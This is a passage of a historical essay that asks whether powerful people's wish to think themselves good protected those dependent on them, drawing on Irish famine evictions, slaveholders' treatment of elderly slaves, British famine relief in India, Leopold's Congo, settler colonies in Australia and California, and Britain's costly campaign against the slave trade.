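Evictions drew plenty of criticism. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, quotes a Cork clergyman who deplored the "horrid clearance system", and says some clearances quickly became notorious. But landlords found more sympathy within their own class. In *The Great Famine and its interpreters, old and new*, Donnelly reports that a Kerry landlord called the destruction of the potato "a blessing to Ireland" in 1852, and that most of the landed elite agreed. The landlord was speaking privately, so he probably meant it.

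Donnelly argues that landlords and British officials "mentally insulated themselves" from what eviction did to people. They told themselves that the small tenants had no future and that Ireland could not progress until farms were larger. Charles Trevelyan, the Treasury official who oversaw relief, wrote in 1848 that smallholdings had "become deserted" through death, emigration or the tenants' inability to live on them, without mentioning eviction. Officials later used similar arguments during India's famines. Landlords who did not want to watch an eviction could hire an agent, who knew the cheapest legal procedure and dealt with the families. These are forms of moral disengagement, the ways people make harm feel acceptable, and they worked best for landlords who would otherwise have felt ashamed.

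Lord Lucan evicted more than 2,000 people from one parish in Mayo, turned the land into grazing farms, and reportedly said that he "would not breed paupers to pay priests".

His neighbour the Marquess of Sligo prided himself on being an enlightened landlord. In the second year of the famine he told his tenants that he would support them, turned most of his mansion into a soup kitchen, and went heavily into debt to import American cornmeal. By 1848 he owed £1,650 to the local poor-relief authority. He then began evicting too, and eventually removed about a quarter of his tenants. He maintained that he was evicting only the idle and dishonest.

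Sligo's tenants were still better off than Lucan's. Because Sligo wanted to be a good landlord, they had food while many others were starving, and perhaps some of them escaped eviction. But when he risked losing the estate by keeping everyone, he came to believe that the tenants he was evicting deserved it. He judged a quarter of his tenants idle just as the bills came due, which suggests that his need for money influenced his view of them.

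Other landlords' reputations are impossible to settle. In some accounts, Sir Robert Gore-Booth, who owned a large estate in County Sligo, packed evicted tenants onto leaky ships for America. In others, he mortgaged the estate to feed his tenants and accepted no rent while the famine lasted.

Irish landlords behaved worse on the whole than Highland ones, but this doesn't show that they were worse people. Fewer than 200,000 people were in serious danger in the Highlands, compared with millions in Ireland, and charity and government provided more of the relief in Scotland. Irish landlords also had a different religion from most of their tenants, and many had never lived near them. Still, the two groups acted much more alike once Highland landlords expected to pay a tax like the one Irish landlords paid.

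### Slaveholders who promised to look after the old

American slaveholders made the most explicit promise. After Britain ended slavery in most of its empire in the 1830s, Southerners answered abolitionists by saying that they cared for their workers from cradle to grave, whereas northern factory owners wore theirs out and then discarded them. An 1841 print by Edward Williams Clay shows a white-haired enslaved couple thanking their master, who promises to spare nothing for their comfort "while a dollar is left to me".

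In *Roll, Jordan, Roll* (1974), the historian Eugene Genovese argued that slaveholders saw labour as a fair return for their protection, and that enslaved people used this idea to claim customary rights, such as time off or a garden. He didn't think it made slavery kind. In *Fatal Self-Deception* (2011), he and Elizabeth Fox-Genovese argued that slaveholders largely believed what they said about themselves. They could believe it despite almost any evidence. After emancipation, the rice planter Charles Manigault wrote of the "kind personal feelings" between masters and slaves, though nine in ten enslaved children on his plantation had died.

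The treatment of elderly slaves is the best test of the promise, because owners had already had most of their work. Price records analysed by the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman show that the price of an enslaved man peaked in his twenties and fell towards zero by about seventy. In the 1850s a healthy young field hand usually sold for more than $1,000. Doddington's *Self-interest, Slavery, and the Exploitation of Elderly Slaves in the American South* describes a Georgia guardian, Susan Dillard, who asked a court to let her sell a man of 68 for $100. She said she would get less for him later, because age would cause him "to depreciate annually", and the court agreed.

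Large plantations usually kept their old people and gave them lighter work, such as cooking, nursing or minding children so that younger women could return to the fields. Owners called this retirement, but it freed other people to work, so it doesn't show how owners treated someone who was of no use at all. Keeping old people was also cheap because there were so few of them. According to census figures in Doddington's *Old Age and American Slavery* (2023), only 3.4 per cent of enslaved people in 1860 were sixty or older. At that rate, a plantation with 100 enslaved people would have had three or four of that age. But if a farmer owned five people and one became too old to work, he would be feeding a fifth of his slaves without getting any work from them.

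About a quarter of enslaved people lived on holdings of fewer than ten. The court records Doddington cites include many small owners, heirs and executors who wanted to get rid of elderly slaves. In 1833 S. J. McMorris of South Carolina asked to sell a woman named Rhoda "on account of her extreme age and consequent expense". Three Virginians dividing an estate in 1862 explained that an auction would let each of them buy the people he wanted, and that those nobody wanted "can be got rid of".

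Others left people behind. Marcus Tuttle, who was leaving South Carolina to seek his fortune, put Burrell, a blind man of seventy, down on a public road and drove on. A neighbour, John Hood, took Burrell in and asked the state to reimburse him. The abolitionist Sarah Grimké visited the poor for a ladies' charity in Charleston and found that nearly all the Black people who applied for help were slaves whose owners had put them out when they became sick or old.

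An owner could also abandon someone by setting him free. Many states required owners to guarantee that anyone they freed was not old, infirm or unable to earn a living, with age limits ranging from 35 to 55. Lawmakers spoke of protecting the aged, but they also wanted to keep white taxpayers from having to support them. We can't tell from the laws how often owners tried this, only that legislators in many states thought it likely enough to forbid. Owners found ways around the laws. James Watkins's mother was seventy and helpless when her owner freed her with an allowance of a peck of corn a week.

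This evidence is biased. An owner who fed an old man until he died had no reason to go to court, so Doddington's records can't show how common such care was. Many of the petitioners were guardians and executors, who had a legal duty to protect the heirs' money. Abolitionists collected the worst stories they could find. But formerly enslaved people gave accounts much like those in the court records, and some were describing owners whom everyone considered kind. William Craft's master was known as "a very humane and Christian man". He sold Craft's elderly father and mother to different buyers because they would soon be worthless and he wanted to replace the old stock with young.

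The petitioners were open about their motives. McMorris told a court in writing that he wanted to sell Rhoda because she was old. He evidently didn't expect his neighbours to think less of him, and he doesn't seem to have been ashamed. The judges didn't object. As his daughter's guardian, he assured the court that he would never propose anything against her interests, so he could sell Rhoda and still feel like a good father. When a powerful person has duties to several people, the wish to see himself as good may only make him loyal to the ones he already counts as his own.

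Other Black people, enslaved or free, provided much of the care that old people did receive. Jane Dougherty, a free woman in Tennessee, asked a court in 1848 to exempt her from a law that would have expelled her from the state. Her mother was old, ill and still enslaved, and the heirs who owned her had scattered and would not help. The court let Dougherty stay, which also spared the heirs the expense of caring for her mother.

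### Frederick Douglass's grandmother

Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery in Maryland, wrote in *Narrative of the Life of Frederick Douglass, an American Slave* (1845) that his grandmother Betsey Bailey's owners found her of little value, built her a hut in the woods and left her to support herself there alone, "thus virtually turning her out to die". Three years later he published an open letter blaming his former master, Thomas Auld, for her treatment.

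Douglass was wrong about Auld. Bailey had belonged to Auld's relatives by marriage, first Andrew Anthony and then Andrew's son John. They had left her in her cabin, nearly destitute and going blind. According to the editors of Douglass's papers, Auld heard about her condition in 1840, sent for her and looked after her in his own home until she died in 1849. Douglass withdrew the charge in September 1849, in *Frederick Douglass to Thomas Auld*, and praised Auld for acting as "a man and a Christian". He apologised in person when they met again in 1877.

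Auld had no legal duty to Bailey, since he didn't own her. She was about 66 in 1840 and could do little work. Fear and profit are therefore unlikely motives. He may have been protecting his reputation, but that depends on when he took her in. Library of America (2015), in its account of the 1877 meeting, suggests that he did so after learning of her condition from Douglass's writings. If so, a famous author had already shamed her owners in print, and Auld had a reputation to protect. But if the editors' date of 1840 is right, Douglass had not yet published anything, and hardly anyone outside the neighbourhood would have known or cared what became of her. Auld would then have acted from kindness, from a sense of what a decent man owed to an old woman of his late wife's family household, or from both.

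Douglass had also heard that Auld had freed all his slaves, and congratulated him on it. But the 1850 census lists at least six people Auld still owned, aged between eight and twenty-four. Auld's son-in-law later told Douglass that Auld was "really a kind-hearted man, and a good master". Auld may well have agreed, since he could remember taking in a blind old woman when her owners would not, even while he went on owning people young enough to work.

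## Did colonial rulers who believed they were doing good protect the people they ruled?

A European official in a nineteenth-century colony usually had more power over the people he ruled than a Highland landlord had over his tenants. The official's subjects could not vote him out, and he had better weapons than they did. He also often believed that he was there for their benefit.

Historians call this belief the civilising mission, the idea that Europeans ruled other peoples to improve them by bringing peace, law, Christianity, schools and trade. Trusteeship was a more legal version, in which a ruler held power as a guardian holds a child's property. Edmund Burke used it in 1783 to attack the East India Company, the trading firm that then governed much of India, telling Parliament that power over other people was a trust and that whoever held it must answer for how he used it. John Stuart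 Mill, who worked for the Company for 35 years, thought despotism legitimate over people he called barbarians, provided that the despot aimed to improve them and succeeded. His view was a form of paternalism, which justifies ruling people by claiming that it is for their own good.

These ideas suited people who wanted an empire anyway, but many officials sincerely saw themselves this way. Rudyard Kipling wrote a story about British officers who risk fever while fighting an Indian famine. Lehigh University's *Representing Famine* points out that hunger itself never threatens his English characters, and contrasts the story with the memories of Pandita Ramabai, an Indian writer who lost her father, mother and sister in the famine of 1876–78. Since officials liked to think of themselves as men who fed the hungry, famine is a fair test of whether that self-image protected anyone.

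### Richard Temple's two famines

In 1866 officials in Orissa, in eastern India, refused to import rice after a drought, and about a million people died. Lord Salisbury, the minister for India in London, did nothing for two months and blamed himself for it long afterwards. When the rains failed in Bihar in 1873, the government was determined not to repeat the disaster. Richard Temple, who took charge of relief, brought in about 450,000 tons of rice, mostly from Burma, and sent officials from village to village to find people in need. Very few people starved.

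Many of Temple's colleagues thought he had overdone the relief. The famine was milder than they had feared, and 100,000 tons of grain were left over. *The Economist* complained that he was teaching Indians to think the government had a duty to keep them alive. An official commission later remarked that "life was preserved, but money was spent profusely" (quoted in Dreze, *Famine Prevention in India*, 1988).

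A much larger drought struck southern and western India in 1876. The new viceroy, Lord Lytton, sent Temple south to keep costs down, and in January 1877 Temple cut the wages on relief works. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Government response*, a man now received a pound of grain and one anna, a small coin, for a full day's labour, and women and children slightly less. The Historical Association's *Lesson 5 Handout* puts the ration at 1,600 calories a day, far too little for someone breaking stones. Temple justified the cut by saying that higher pay might make people dependent on relief.

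William Cornish, the chief public health officer in Madras, objected that men could not do hard labour on so little food, and the government soon adopted his more generous scale. ThePrint, an Indian news site, cites journalists who reported that famine victims stopped Temple's carriage and made him get out and look at a dead body by the road. Estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 5.5 million to 10 million. Maharatna (1992), in *The Demography of Indian Famines*, calculated 8.2 million. Temple's wage lasted only a few months, so it can explain only part of these deaths.

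Temple had much the same power in both famines. If his wish to be a good man had protected the people of Bihar, it should have protected southerners too. The main difference was what his superiors wanted. Lehigh University's *Sir Richard Temple* (2017) describes him as "stung by criticism" of his earlier generosity. The comparison isn't perfect, because the second famine covered a far larger area and a more generous man might have lost the job. But Temple doesn't seem to have thought he was doing wrong. He could tell himself that a starvation wage saved Indians from idleness, so he could please Lytton without thinking worse of himself. Salisbury was again minister for India in 1877, and his remorse over Orissa did not prevent the wage cut.

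Britain's need for Indians did not protect them either. The government relied largely on land tax and recruited Indian soldiers for its wars. But Dreze explains that famine mostly killed landless labourers and village craftsmen. Drought stopped work in the fields, so they lost their wages and could not buy the food that was usually still on sale. They paid little land tax and there were plenty of them, so the government could depend heavily on Indians as a whole and still do without millions of the poorest.

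Roy (2016) argues in *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* that critics of British rule exaggerate what officials could have done. As late as 1931, taxes came to only about 3 per cent of India's national income. In the 1890s a revenue officer could visit a few dozen villages at most, and often discovered a famine only when starving people wandered into his district. Roy's argument helps explain why relief usually started late, but it does not explain the Temple wage, because by then the government had found the hungry and put them to work.

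### The Famine Codes

The famine deaths of 1876–78 led to a commission of inquiry, which in 1880 called famine relief "a paramount duty of the State". It argued partly from noblesse oblige, saying that the government was in the position of a landlord to India's farmers. Dreze finds it hard to tell what motivated such language. Officials may have felt compassion, but they also had reason to fear unrest, lost revenue and embarrassment in Britain.

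Whatever its motives, the commission proposed rules that relied less on officials' kindness. These became the Famine Codes, which the provinces adopted from the 1880s. Local officials had to watch for signs of famine, and could open small relief works as a test. If many people came, the government declared a famine and offered work near their homes to everyone who asked. It paid them just enough to live on, and gave food or money to those who could not work. The commission assumed that only desperate people would do hard labour for so little, so officials would not have to judge who deserved help. Earlier schemes had tested need by making people walk long distances or live in camps. Officials gave up these tests after finding that some people would rather die than accept relief that way.

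Dreze thinks the Codes made it much harder for officials to neglect a famine by staying ignorant of it. In the dictator games, many people left the recipient's payoffs hidden when they could. A district officer who had to report on crops and open test works could not avoid the facts so easily.

The Codes were still harsh, and they didn't always work. Between 1880 and 1896 officials kept local crop failures from becoming major famines, but two severe droughts then killed millions of people. Dreze blames the deaths on low wages, disease and the government's refusal to interfere with the grain trade even when food was short across the country. Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023) argues that state relief could never have been enough, partly because upper castes kept the lowest castes away from safe water. But the government could have raised the wages it paid and restricted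 grain exports, since it controlled both.

### Did famine end with British rule?

In a 2026 debate about who should control superhuman AI, one participant claimed that India's famines stopped at once when British rule ended in 1947. Maharatna's estimates of deaths above normal levels complicate that claim.

| Crisis | Estimated extra deaths |
|---|---|
| 1876–78 | 8.2 million |
| 1896–97 | 2.6 to 4.1 million |
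| 1899–1900 | 3.0 to 4.4 million |
| 1907–08 | 2.1 to 3.2 million |
| Bengal, 1943–44 | 2.1 million |
| Bihar, 1966–67 | Little sign of many extra deaths, but poor records |
| Maharashtra, 1972–73 | 70,000 to 133,000 |

The older figures are rough. For example, totals for 1896–97 based on official estimates exceed 5 million. But India clearly had no major famine for about 35 years after 1908, while Britain still ruled it. People did not have more to eat in those years, since by Dreze's figures grain production per head fell by about a quarter between the decade after 1906 and the decade after 1936. Better relief probably helped, and so did railways. Roy cites research by Robin Burgess and Dave Donaldson, who found that once a railway reached an average district, a shortage of rain almost stopped causing famine there.

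Then in 1942 Japan conquered Burma, which had supplied Bengal with rice. The army was buying food, traders and families were hoarding it, and prices rose beyond what labourers could pay. Maharatna estimates that 2.1 million people died, fewer than the commonly quoted 3 million. The provincial government never declared a famine under the Code, and Dreze says it ignored the Code deliberately, for political reasons. Thomas Rutherford, Bengal's acting governor, told the viceroy in October 1943 that he lacked the food for the rations the Code required. In London, Winston Churchill's war cabinet turned down repeated requests for ships to carry grain. Some historians blame Churchill's contempt for Indians and others the shortage of ships, but in either case the cabinet put winning the war first.

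The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known explanation for why this did not happen again. Rulers don't go hungry in a famine, so they may have little personal reason to prevent one. Elections and a free press give them a reason, because newspapers report the deaths and voters punish the politicians responsible. Newspapers also inform the government of problems its own officials would rather hide. China was also free of foreign control, but it had neither a free press nor competitive elections, and tens of millions of people died in its famine of 1959–61.

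Roy objects that democracy cannot be the cause of famine's decline in India, which began around 1915, long before the country was a democracy. He treats the Bengal famine as a minor exception, but it seems a larger one. The Codes worked for decades when relief was affordable and nobody important objected, and then officials set them aside when they had a war to fight. Independent India kept much the same rules, renamed Scarcity Manuals, but its politicians had stronger reasons to apply them. In 1966–67 Bihar's grain harvest fell to roughly half its usual size, and the government imported huge amounts of food. During the drought of 1972–73, relief works employed up to 5 million of Maharashtra's more than 50 million people.

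The claim made in the 2026 debate is about half right. Famines that killed millions ended when British rule ended, but most of the improvement had come earlier. Elections do not always prevent famine either. Bangladesh, formerly the eastern part of British Bengal, held an election in 1973 and suffered a severe famine the next year. *Famines and Economics* (Ravallion, 1996) lists a closed political regime as one of several things that make famine more likely, along with poverty, poor infrastructure and an unprepared government.

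### Leopold's Congo

Leopold II, king of the Belgians, spent years building a reputation as a friend of Africa. In 1876 he hosted a conference of explorers in Brussels and promised to fight the slave trade and open the centre of the continent to science. In private he told his ambassador in London that he wanted a slice of "this magnificent African cake". In 1885 the great powers recognised him as sovereign of the Congo Free State, a territory more than seventy times the size of Belgium. He owned it personally and never went there.

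In the 1890s the world began buying large quantities of rubber for tyres, and wild rubber vines grew throughout the Congo's forests. Leopold's government claimed the forests as vacant land and made villagers collect the rubber. Soldiers held women hostage until their husbands delivered enough. Officers wanted proof that soldiers had not wasted cartridges on hunting, so soldiers brought back the right hands of people they had shot. Some cut hands off living people to make up the number. Agents earned bonuses for the rubber they sent down the river. Nobody had counted the population beforehand, so estimates of how far it fell range from about one million people to more than ten million.

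Leopold depended on forced labour as much as any slaveholder did, but he had much less reason to keep his Congolese workers alive. An American planter who worked a field hand to death lost the $1,000 he had paid, whereas a rubber agent had paid nothing for the villagers and would soon go home. The vines were also running out, and rubber plantations in Asia would eventually undercut the Congo's prices, so it was profitable to take as much rubber as possible quickly. Being needed therefore gives people little protection when the powerful can force them to work and don't expect to need them for long.

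Critics outside the Congo did much more to end this regime than the conscience of anyone inside it. Edmund Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that ships arrived from the Congo full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying for the rubber. In 1903 a British consul, Roger Casement, travelled upriver and took statements from survivors. The two men helped found the Congo Reform Association, whose speakers showed missionaries' photographs of mutilated people to large audiences in Britain and the United States.

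Leopold's own measures mostly protected his reputation. In 1896 he appointed a commission of missionaries to protect the Congolese, but chose men who lived far from the main rubber districts. Under pressure from Britain, he sent three judges to investigate in 1904, and they confirmed much of what Casement had reported. When they told Paul Costermans, the acting governor-general, what they had found, he fell into despair and killed himself about two weeks later. Shame may have been the reason, but we can't be sure. If so, he felt it only after outsiders had shown him what his administration was doing.

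Before Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908, he had most of its records burned. The worst violence declined after the takeover, partly because wild rubber was losing value, but forced labour continued. Leopold is a poor test of whether moral self-image restrains rulers, because there is little sign that he cared about being good. He did care a great deal about his reputation, which reformers could threaten.

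### Where settlers wanted only the land

Colonial governments in India and the Congo needed living people to supply taxes, soldiers or rubber, but settlers in much of Australia and North America wanted land that other people were living on. Wolfe (2006), in *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native*, argued that this kind of colonialism works by getting rid of native societies and building a new one in their place. He distinguished this from genocide, though it has often led to genocide, because settlers can also remove people from their land, confine them to reserves or absorb their children. American rules about ancestry are one of his examples. People with any African ancestry usually counted as black, which gave slaveholders more slaves, while people with too little Native ancestry did not count as Indian, which left fewer people with a claim to land.

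Within a few years, settlers in California went from using Native people as workers to killing them. Before 1848, ranchers there relied on Native workers, and Native people did much of the digging in the first months of the Gold Rush. Then tens of thousands of newcomers arrived who wanted the goldfields and could do the work themselves. The historian Benjamin Madley, in *An American Genocide* (2016), estimates that California's Native population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in the early 1870s. Disease and hunger killed many, but Madley calculates that settlers, militias and soldiers killed at least 9,400 and perhaps more than 16,000. The state paid for many militia expeditions, and Congress reimbursed it for much of the money.

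Being useful still helped some people, but it harmed others. John Bidwell, a rancher at Chico, shielded the Mechoopda families who worked for him from neighbours who wanted to drive them out. The 1850 Act for the Government and Protection of Indians let settlers take custody of Native children and make them work. Kidnappers sometimes killed the parents to sell the children.

Sheep farmers spread across Tasmania in the 1820s, and Aboriginal people fought them. The governor, George Arthur, was a devout evangelical who wanted to treat Aboriginal people humanely, but he also had a colony of wool-growers to defend. He declared martial law in 1828. In 1830 he offered rewards for captured Aboriginal people and sent about 2,200 men across the island in a line to drive the survivors into a peninsula. In London the colonial secretary, Sir George Murray, warned him that the extinction of Aboriginal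 Tasmanians would leave "an indelible stain" on the character of the British government, but Murray did not propose to stop the settlers from taking land.

George Augustus Robinson, a builder and lay preacher, persuaded most of the survivors to give themselves up. The government moved about 200 of them to Flinders Island, where Robinson gave them clothes, English names and religious lessons. Most soon died, and only 47 remained when they left in 1847. Arthur came to regret that Britain had not made a treaty with Aboriginal Tasmanians at the beginning. His regret seems genuine, but by then he had cleared Tasmania for the settlers.

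Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women who lived with seal hunters on the islands to the north. The sealers had no civilising mission. They had kidnapped some of these women and bought others, and often treated them brutally, but they needed them alive because they depended on their skill at hunting seals and birds.

### The protectors of Port Phillip

Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had led the campaign in Parliament to abolish slavery, chaired the Select Committee on Aborigines, which reported in 1837. It concluded that contact with Europeans had been a disaster for native peoples in most British settlements, and that Britain had a duty to protect them. It argued that governors answerable to London should be responsible for that protection, because the settlers' assemblies would have an interest in the land. The committee wanted more missionaries, fairer treatment and officials called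 protectors, but it did not ask Britain to give up its colonies.

The government tried the idea at Port Phillip, now the Australian state of Victoria. In 1838 it appointed Robinson as chief protector, with four assistants, for an area slightly larger than Great Britain. They were supposed to live among Aboriginal people, learn their languages, defend them from violence and teach them to farm. Courts would not accept evidence from Aboriginal witnesses, who could not swear a Christian oath, so a protector who learned of a massacre could rarely prove who had done it. One assistant, Charles Sievwright, kept investigating killings in the west of the district. Settlers hated him, and the governor suspended him in 1842 over accusations about his private life and his accounts.

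Meanwhile, sheep ate the roots that Aboriginal people had lived on. The authorities abolished the protectorate at the end of 1849, after a committee of the colonial legislature judged it a failure. The district's Aboriginal population had fallen from at least 10,000 in 1835 to around 2,000 by the early 1850s.

The protectorate was an expensive failure, though the money was trivial compared with the value of the land. British politicians were willing to pay five men's salaries to feel that they had done their duty. But Aboriginal people could not have had enough to eat unless millions of sheep were kept out of Victoria, and the politicians would not do that.

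### Northern cattle stations

Aboriginal people had more bargaining power on the cattle stations of northern Australia. At first, settlers there also killed people who speared their cattle. But few white labourers would live somewhere so hot and remote, so from the late nineteenth century station owners relied on Aboriginal stockmen, cooks and guides. Whole communities camped on the stations, often on their own ancestral land. In *Born in the Cattle* (1987), the historian Ann McGrath describes stockmen who took pride in their work and used the quiet wet season for ceremonies.

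Station owners' need for workers kept communities alive and on their land, but the owners still treated their workers badly. They usually paid in flour, tea, beef and tobacco, with little or no money. In the 1940s the anthropologists Ronald and Catherine Berndt found wretched housing, poor food and high infant mortality on stations owned by the Vestey family, rich British meat traders.

It also did not last. In 1966 an industrial tribunal decided that Aboriginal stockmen should receive equal wages from the end of 1968. Also in 1966, about 200 Gurindji people walked off Wave Hill station, one of the Vesteys' properties, and later demanded their land back. Owners were already turning to fences, trucks and helicopters, and the new wages gave them another reason to use fewer workers. Many stations dismissed their stockmen and told the families to leave. Some owners had known these families for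 two or three generations and had liked to say they looked after them.

### How officials excused the harm

The psychologist Albert Bandura, who introduced the term moral disengagement, described eight methods of it, including using euphemisms, claiming a noble purpose, comparing the harm with something worse, and blaming the victim or somebody else. Colonial officials used all of these. Officers of Queensland's Native Police wrote in their reports that they had "dispersed" Aboriginal people when they had shot them. Leopold's defenders reminded critics that he had fought Arab slave traders.

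In January 1851, California's first governor, Peter Burnett, told the legislature that a war of extermination would continue until the Indians were extinct. He said he expected this with "painful regret", but that it was "beyond the power or wisdom of man to avert". Most of the genocide had not yet happened, and averting it was partly within his power, since he was calling out militias at the time.

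People in Britain had similar excuses for famine in India. Frederickson, a literary scholar at the University of California, Davis, finds that British newspapers in the late 1870s blamed the famine on India's having too many people or too few railways. Both explanations were partly true, since railways did later help. But they made Britain seem less responsible, and readers could feel sorry for the starving without thinking about the taxes those people paid or the growing inequality that left some Indians unable to buy food.

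If Burnett had not cared about being good, he would not have needed such excuses and could have said that settlers wanted the land. His speech was public, so he may only have been protecting his reputation, but officials often argued the same way when they wrote privately to each other. Their wish to be good affected what they wrote more than what they did.

The idea of a civilising mission made it easier for colonial officials to excuse the harm they did. An official who thought of himself as a teacher could treat hunger as a lesson in self-reliance and the loss of a people's land as their introduction to farming. If they resisted, he could take it as proof that they needed more teaching. He also judged his own success and did not have to answer to the people he ruled.

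### Conscience and critics

Some officials acted on conscience even when doing so harmed them. Sievwright lost his post, and Cornish publicly contradicted a man the viceroy had sent. But the most conscientious people were seldom the most powerful. An official who objected to a policy could usually resign or protest, and somebody else would carry it out. Conscientious officials made the most difference when they reported the facts to people who could overrule the official in charge.

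Facts seem to have worked better than appeals to principle. *Inaccurate Conceptions* (2008), a history of the arguments over famine policy, finds that the government gave little consideration to critics who attacked its free-market ideas, but that specific evidence about how its policies worked was more effective. Cornish argued about how much food a labouring man needs, and Morel about what ships were carrying. Officials could dismiss critics as sentimental, as Lytton did when he complained of "humanitarian hysterics", but evidence of this kind was harder to explain away.

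Outside critics did not always take the side of the weak. Those who attacked Temple in 1874 cared more about money than about Bihar's labourers, and their attacks made him harsher. Settlers in Australia also criticised the government, and they were closer, louder and more united than Buxton's friends in London.

Even a determined official had limited power to restrain his fellow colonists. In June 1838 a group of stockmen murdered about 28 Aboriginal people, mostly women, children and old men, at Myall Creek in New South Wales. The governor, George Gipps, and his attorney general, John Plunkett, insisted on a prosecution, although local landowners paid for the defence and newspapers angrily attacked the two men. A jury acquitted eleven stockmen in the first trial. Plunkett tried seven of them again for another of the murders, and the colony hanged them in December. Killings continued elsewhere,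 but settlers took more care to burn the bodies and keep quiet, and some switched to poisoned flour.

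## Have the powerful ever paid a high price for those who could give nothing back?

Protecting Aboriginal people at Port Phillip cost Britain five officials' salaries and some supplies. In the same years the Royal Navy kept a squadron off West Africa to stop other countries' ships from carrying slaves to Brazil and Cuba. The captives on those ships paid Britain no taxes and had no way to threaten it. If the wish to be good has ever led a powerful country to make a large sacrifice for people with no leverage over it, the squadron is probably the best example.

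Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed a law to free more than 800,000 slaves in the colonies. Britain also spent decades bribing and threatening other countries until Cuba, the last big importer, banned the trade in 1867. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), call this the most expensive moral effort by any state in modern history. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the effort, mostly from disease, and that it cost an average of 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years.

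### Where the 1.8 per cent comes from

Kaufmann and Pape added together the government's spending and the money Britons would have earned or saved by continuing to trade slaves and use slave labour.

| Source of loss | Share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Slave trade, including supplies for it | 0.55% |
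| Fewer exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Fewer exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping sugar | 0.23% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
| Total, as published | 1.78% |

The rows add up to 1.95 per cent. The difference from the stated total equals the figure for West African exports, so perhaps Kaufmann and Pape left that figure out because it overlaps with the row above. Government spending in the first two rows comes to only 0.14 per cent. Most of the rest is income that Britain gave up.

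The historian Alan Lester objects to how people have used this total. Campaigners for a memorial to the squadron's sailors have said that the squadron alone cost Britain 2 per cent of its GDP, about forty times the figure in the table. Lester is right to object, and giving up the profits of a crime isn't generosity. But it is still evidence about motives, since a country that cared only about money would have kept the profits. The bigger weakness is that nobody can know how much Britain would otherwise have traded, so the total could be far from correct.

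The squadron was still a serious commitment. At its peak in the 1840s, the campaign used about 15 per cent of the navy's active warships. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), which summarises research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, reports that the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and took about 150,000 people off them. British officials apprenticed many of those people to local masters or enlisted them in the army, rather than simply freeing them. The patrols did little to shrink the trade until 1850, when British warships attacked slavers in Brazilian harbours and Brazil finally enforced a ban.

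### Was slavery already failing?

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up very little by abolishing slavery. In his account, the sugar colonies had been declining since the American Revolution and survived only because Britain protected them from competition, and Britain acted once slavery was no longer profitable.

Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), whose title means economic suicide. Using the kind of trade statistics Williams had relied on, he showed that the West Indies' share of British trade was still rising in the early nineteenth century and fell only well after 1807. Kaufmann and Pape's figures are consistent with his. Between 1791 and 1805 British ships carried 52 per cent of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and in 1805 British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar. By 1850 the colonies' share of sugar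 production was 15 per cent.

Most historians now side with Drescher about 1807, though Williams still has defenders, including one who wrote to The New York Review of Books that newer economic research supports Williams. The case is less clear for 1833, when planters in Jamaica were struggling with exhausted soil but those in British Guiana were still doing very well.

The historian Nicholas Radburn argues in *Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries* that abolition didn't endanger the British Empire, because trade with India was overtaking trade with the Caribbean. He also thinks the abolition campaign later benefited Britain by giving its navy a pretext to police the seas and attack African rulers who refused to sign treaties. Kaufmann and Pape doubt that this was a motive. The navy's West African bases were almost useless for anything but the campaign until the 1880s, and nobody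 could have foreseen in 1807 that Europeans would then divide up Africa.

### A nation's opinion of itself

Many Britons thought slavery was wrong long before they acted against it. The historian Christopher Brown wrote *Moral Capital* (2006) to explain the delay. During the quarrel over American independence, British writers mocked the colonists for demanding liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists replied that British merchants shipped the slaves. Neither side changed much at first, but slavery had become something a nation could be blamed for. After Britain lost the war, supporting abolition became a way for Britons to recover their self-respect.

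That sounds much like moral self-image, with a nation in place of a person. Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, also says that nearly all abolitionists had another purpose that mattered at least as much to them. Thomas Clarkson, who did more than anyone to build the movement, joined it in his early twenties partly to make a name for himself. Brown doesn't think this made Clarkson insincere.

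The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives a similar explanation in *The Honor Code* (2010), but he calls the motive honour. In the Five Books interview *The best books on Honour*, he says Britons knew that abolition would cost them money and went ahead because British honour required it. He says workers joined in because they were learning to take pride in manual labour, which colonial slavery treated as degrading. David Brion Davis, a historian of slavery, reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books and thought it left out too much, above all the new religious ideas that changed how people saw slavery.

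Honour combines self-respect with a need for other people's esteem, according to a review from the Carnegie Council. Britons wanted to be better than the Americans and the French, and wanted them to notice. After Napoleon restored slavery in France's colonies in 1802, abolition became more attractive in Britain because it would show that the British were superior.

Kaufmann and Pape put more weight on religion. Protestant Dissenters, such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists, supplied most of the movement's money and organisers. They saw slavery as one of several connected evils, along with a corrupt Church of England and an aristocracy that shut them out of public life. Many of them believed that God punished nations. In 1807 James Stephen, an evangelical lawyer, told readers who wondered why England was suffering through a long war to "look to Africa and to the West Indies".

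Someone who expects God to punish her country may be restrained even when no human being is watching, because she believes she can't deceive God. But this fear isn't the same as wanting to think well of herself, and a ruler who doesn't believe in such a God won't feel it. Fear of God may not explain everyone, though. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade because they thought it was too inhumane to continue, even though they said they expected to lose sales to Africa if it ended.

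### Who decided and who paid

The cutlers could sign a petition, but few could vote. In 1807 almost every member of Parliament was a gentleman, and only about thirty, whom opponents mocked as the Saints, could be counted on to oppose slavery for religious reasons.

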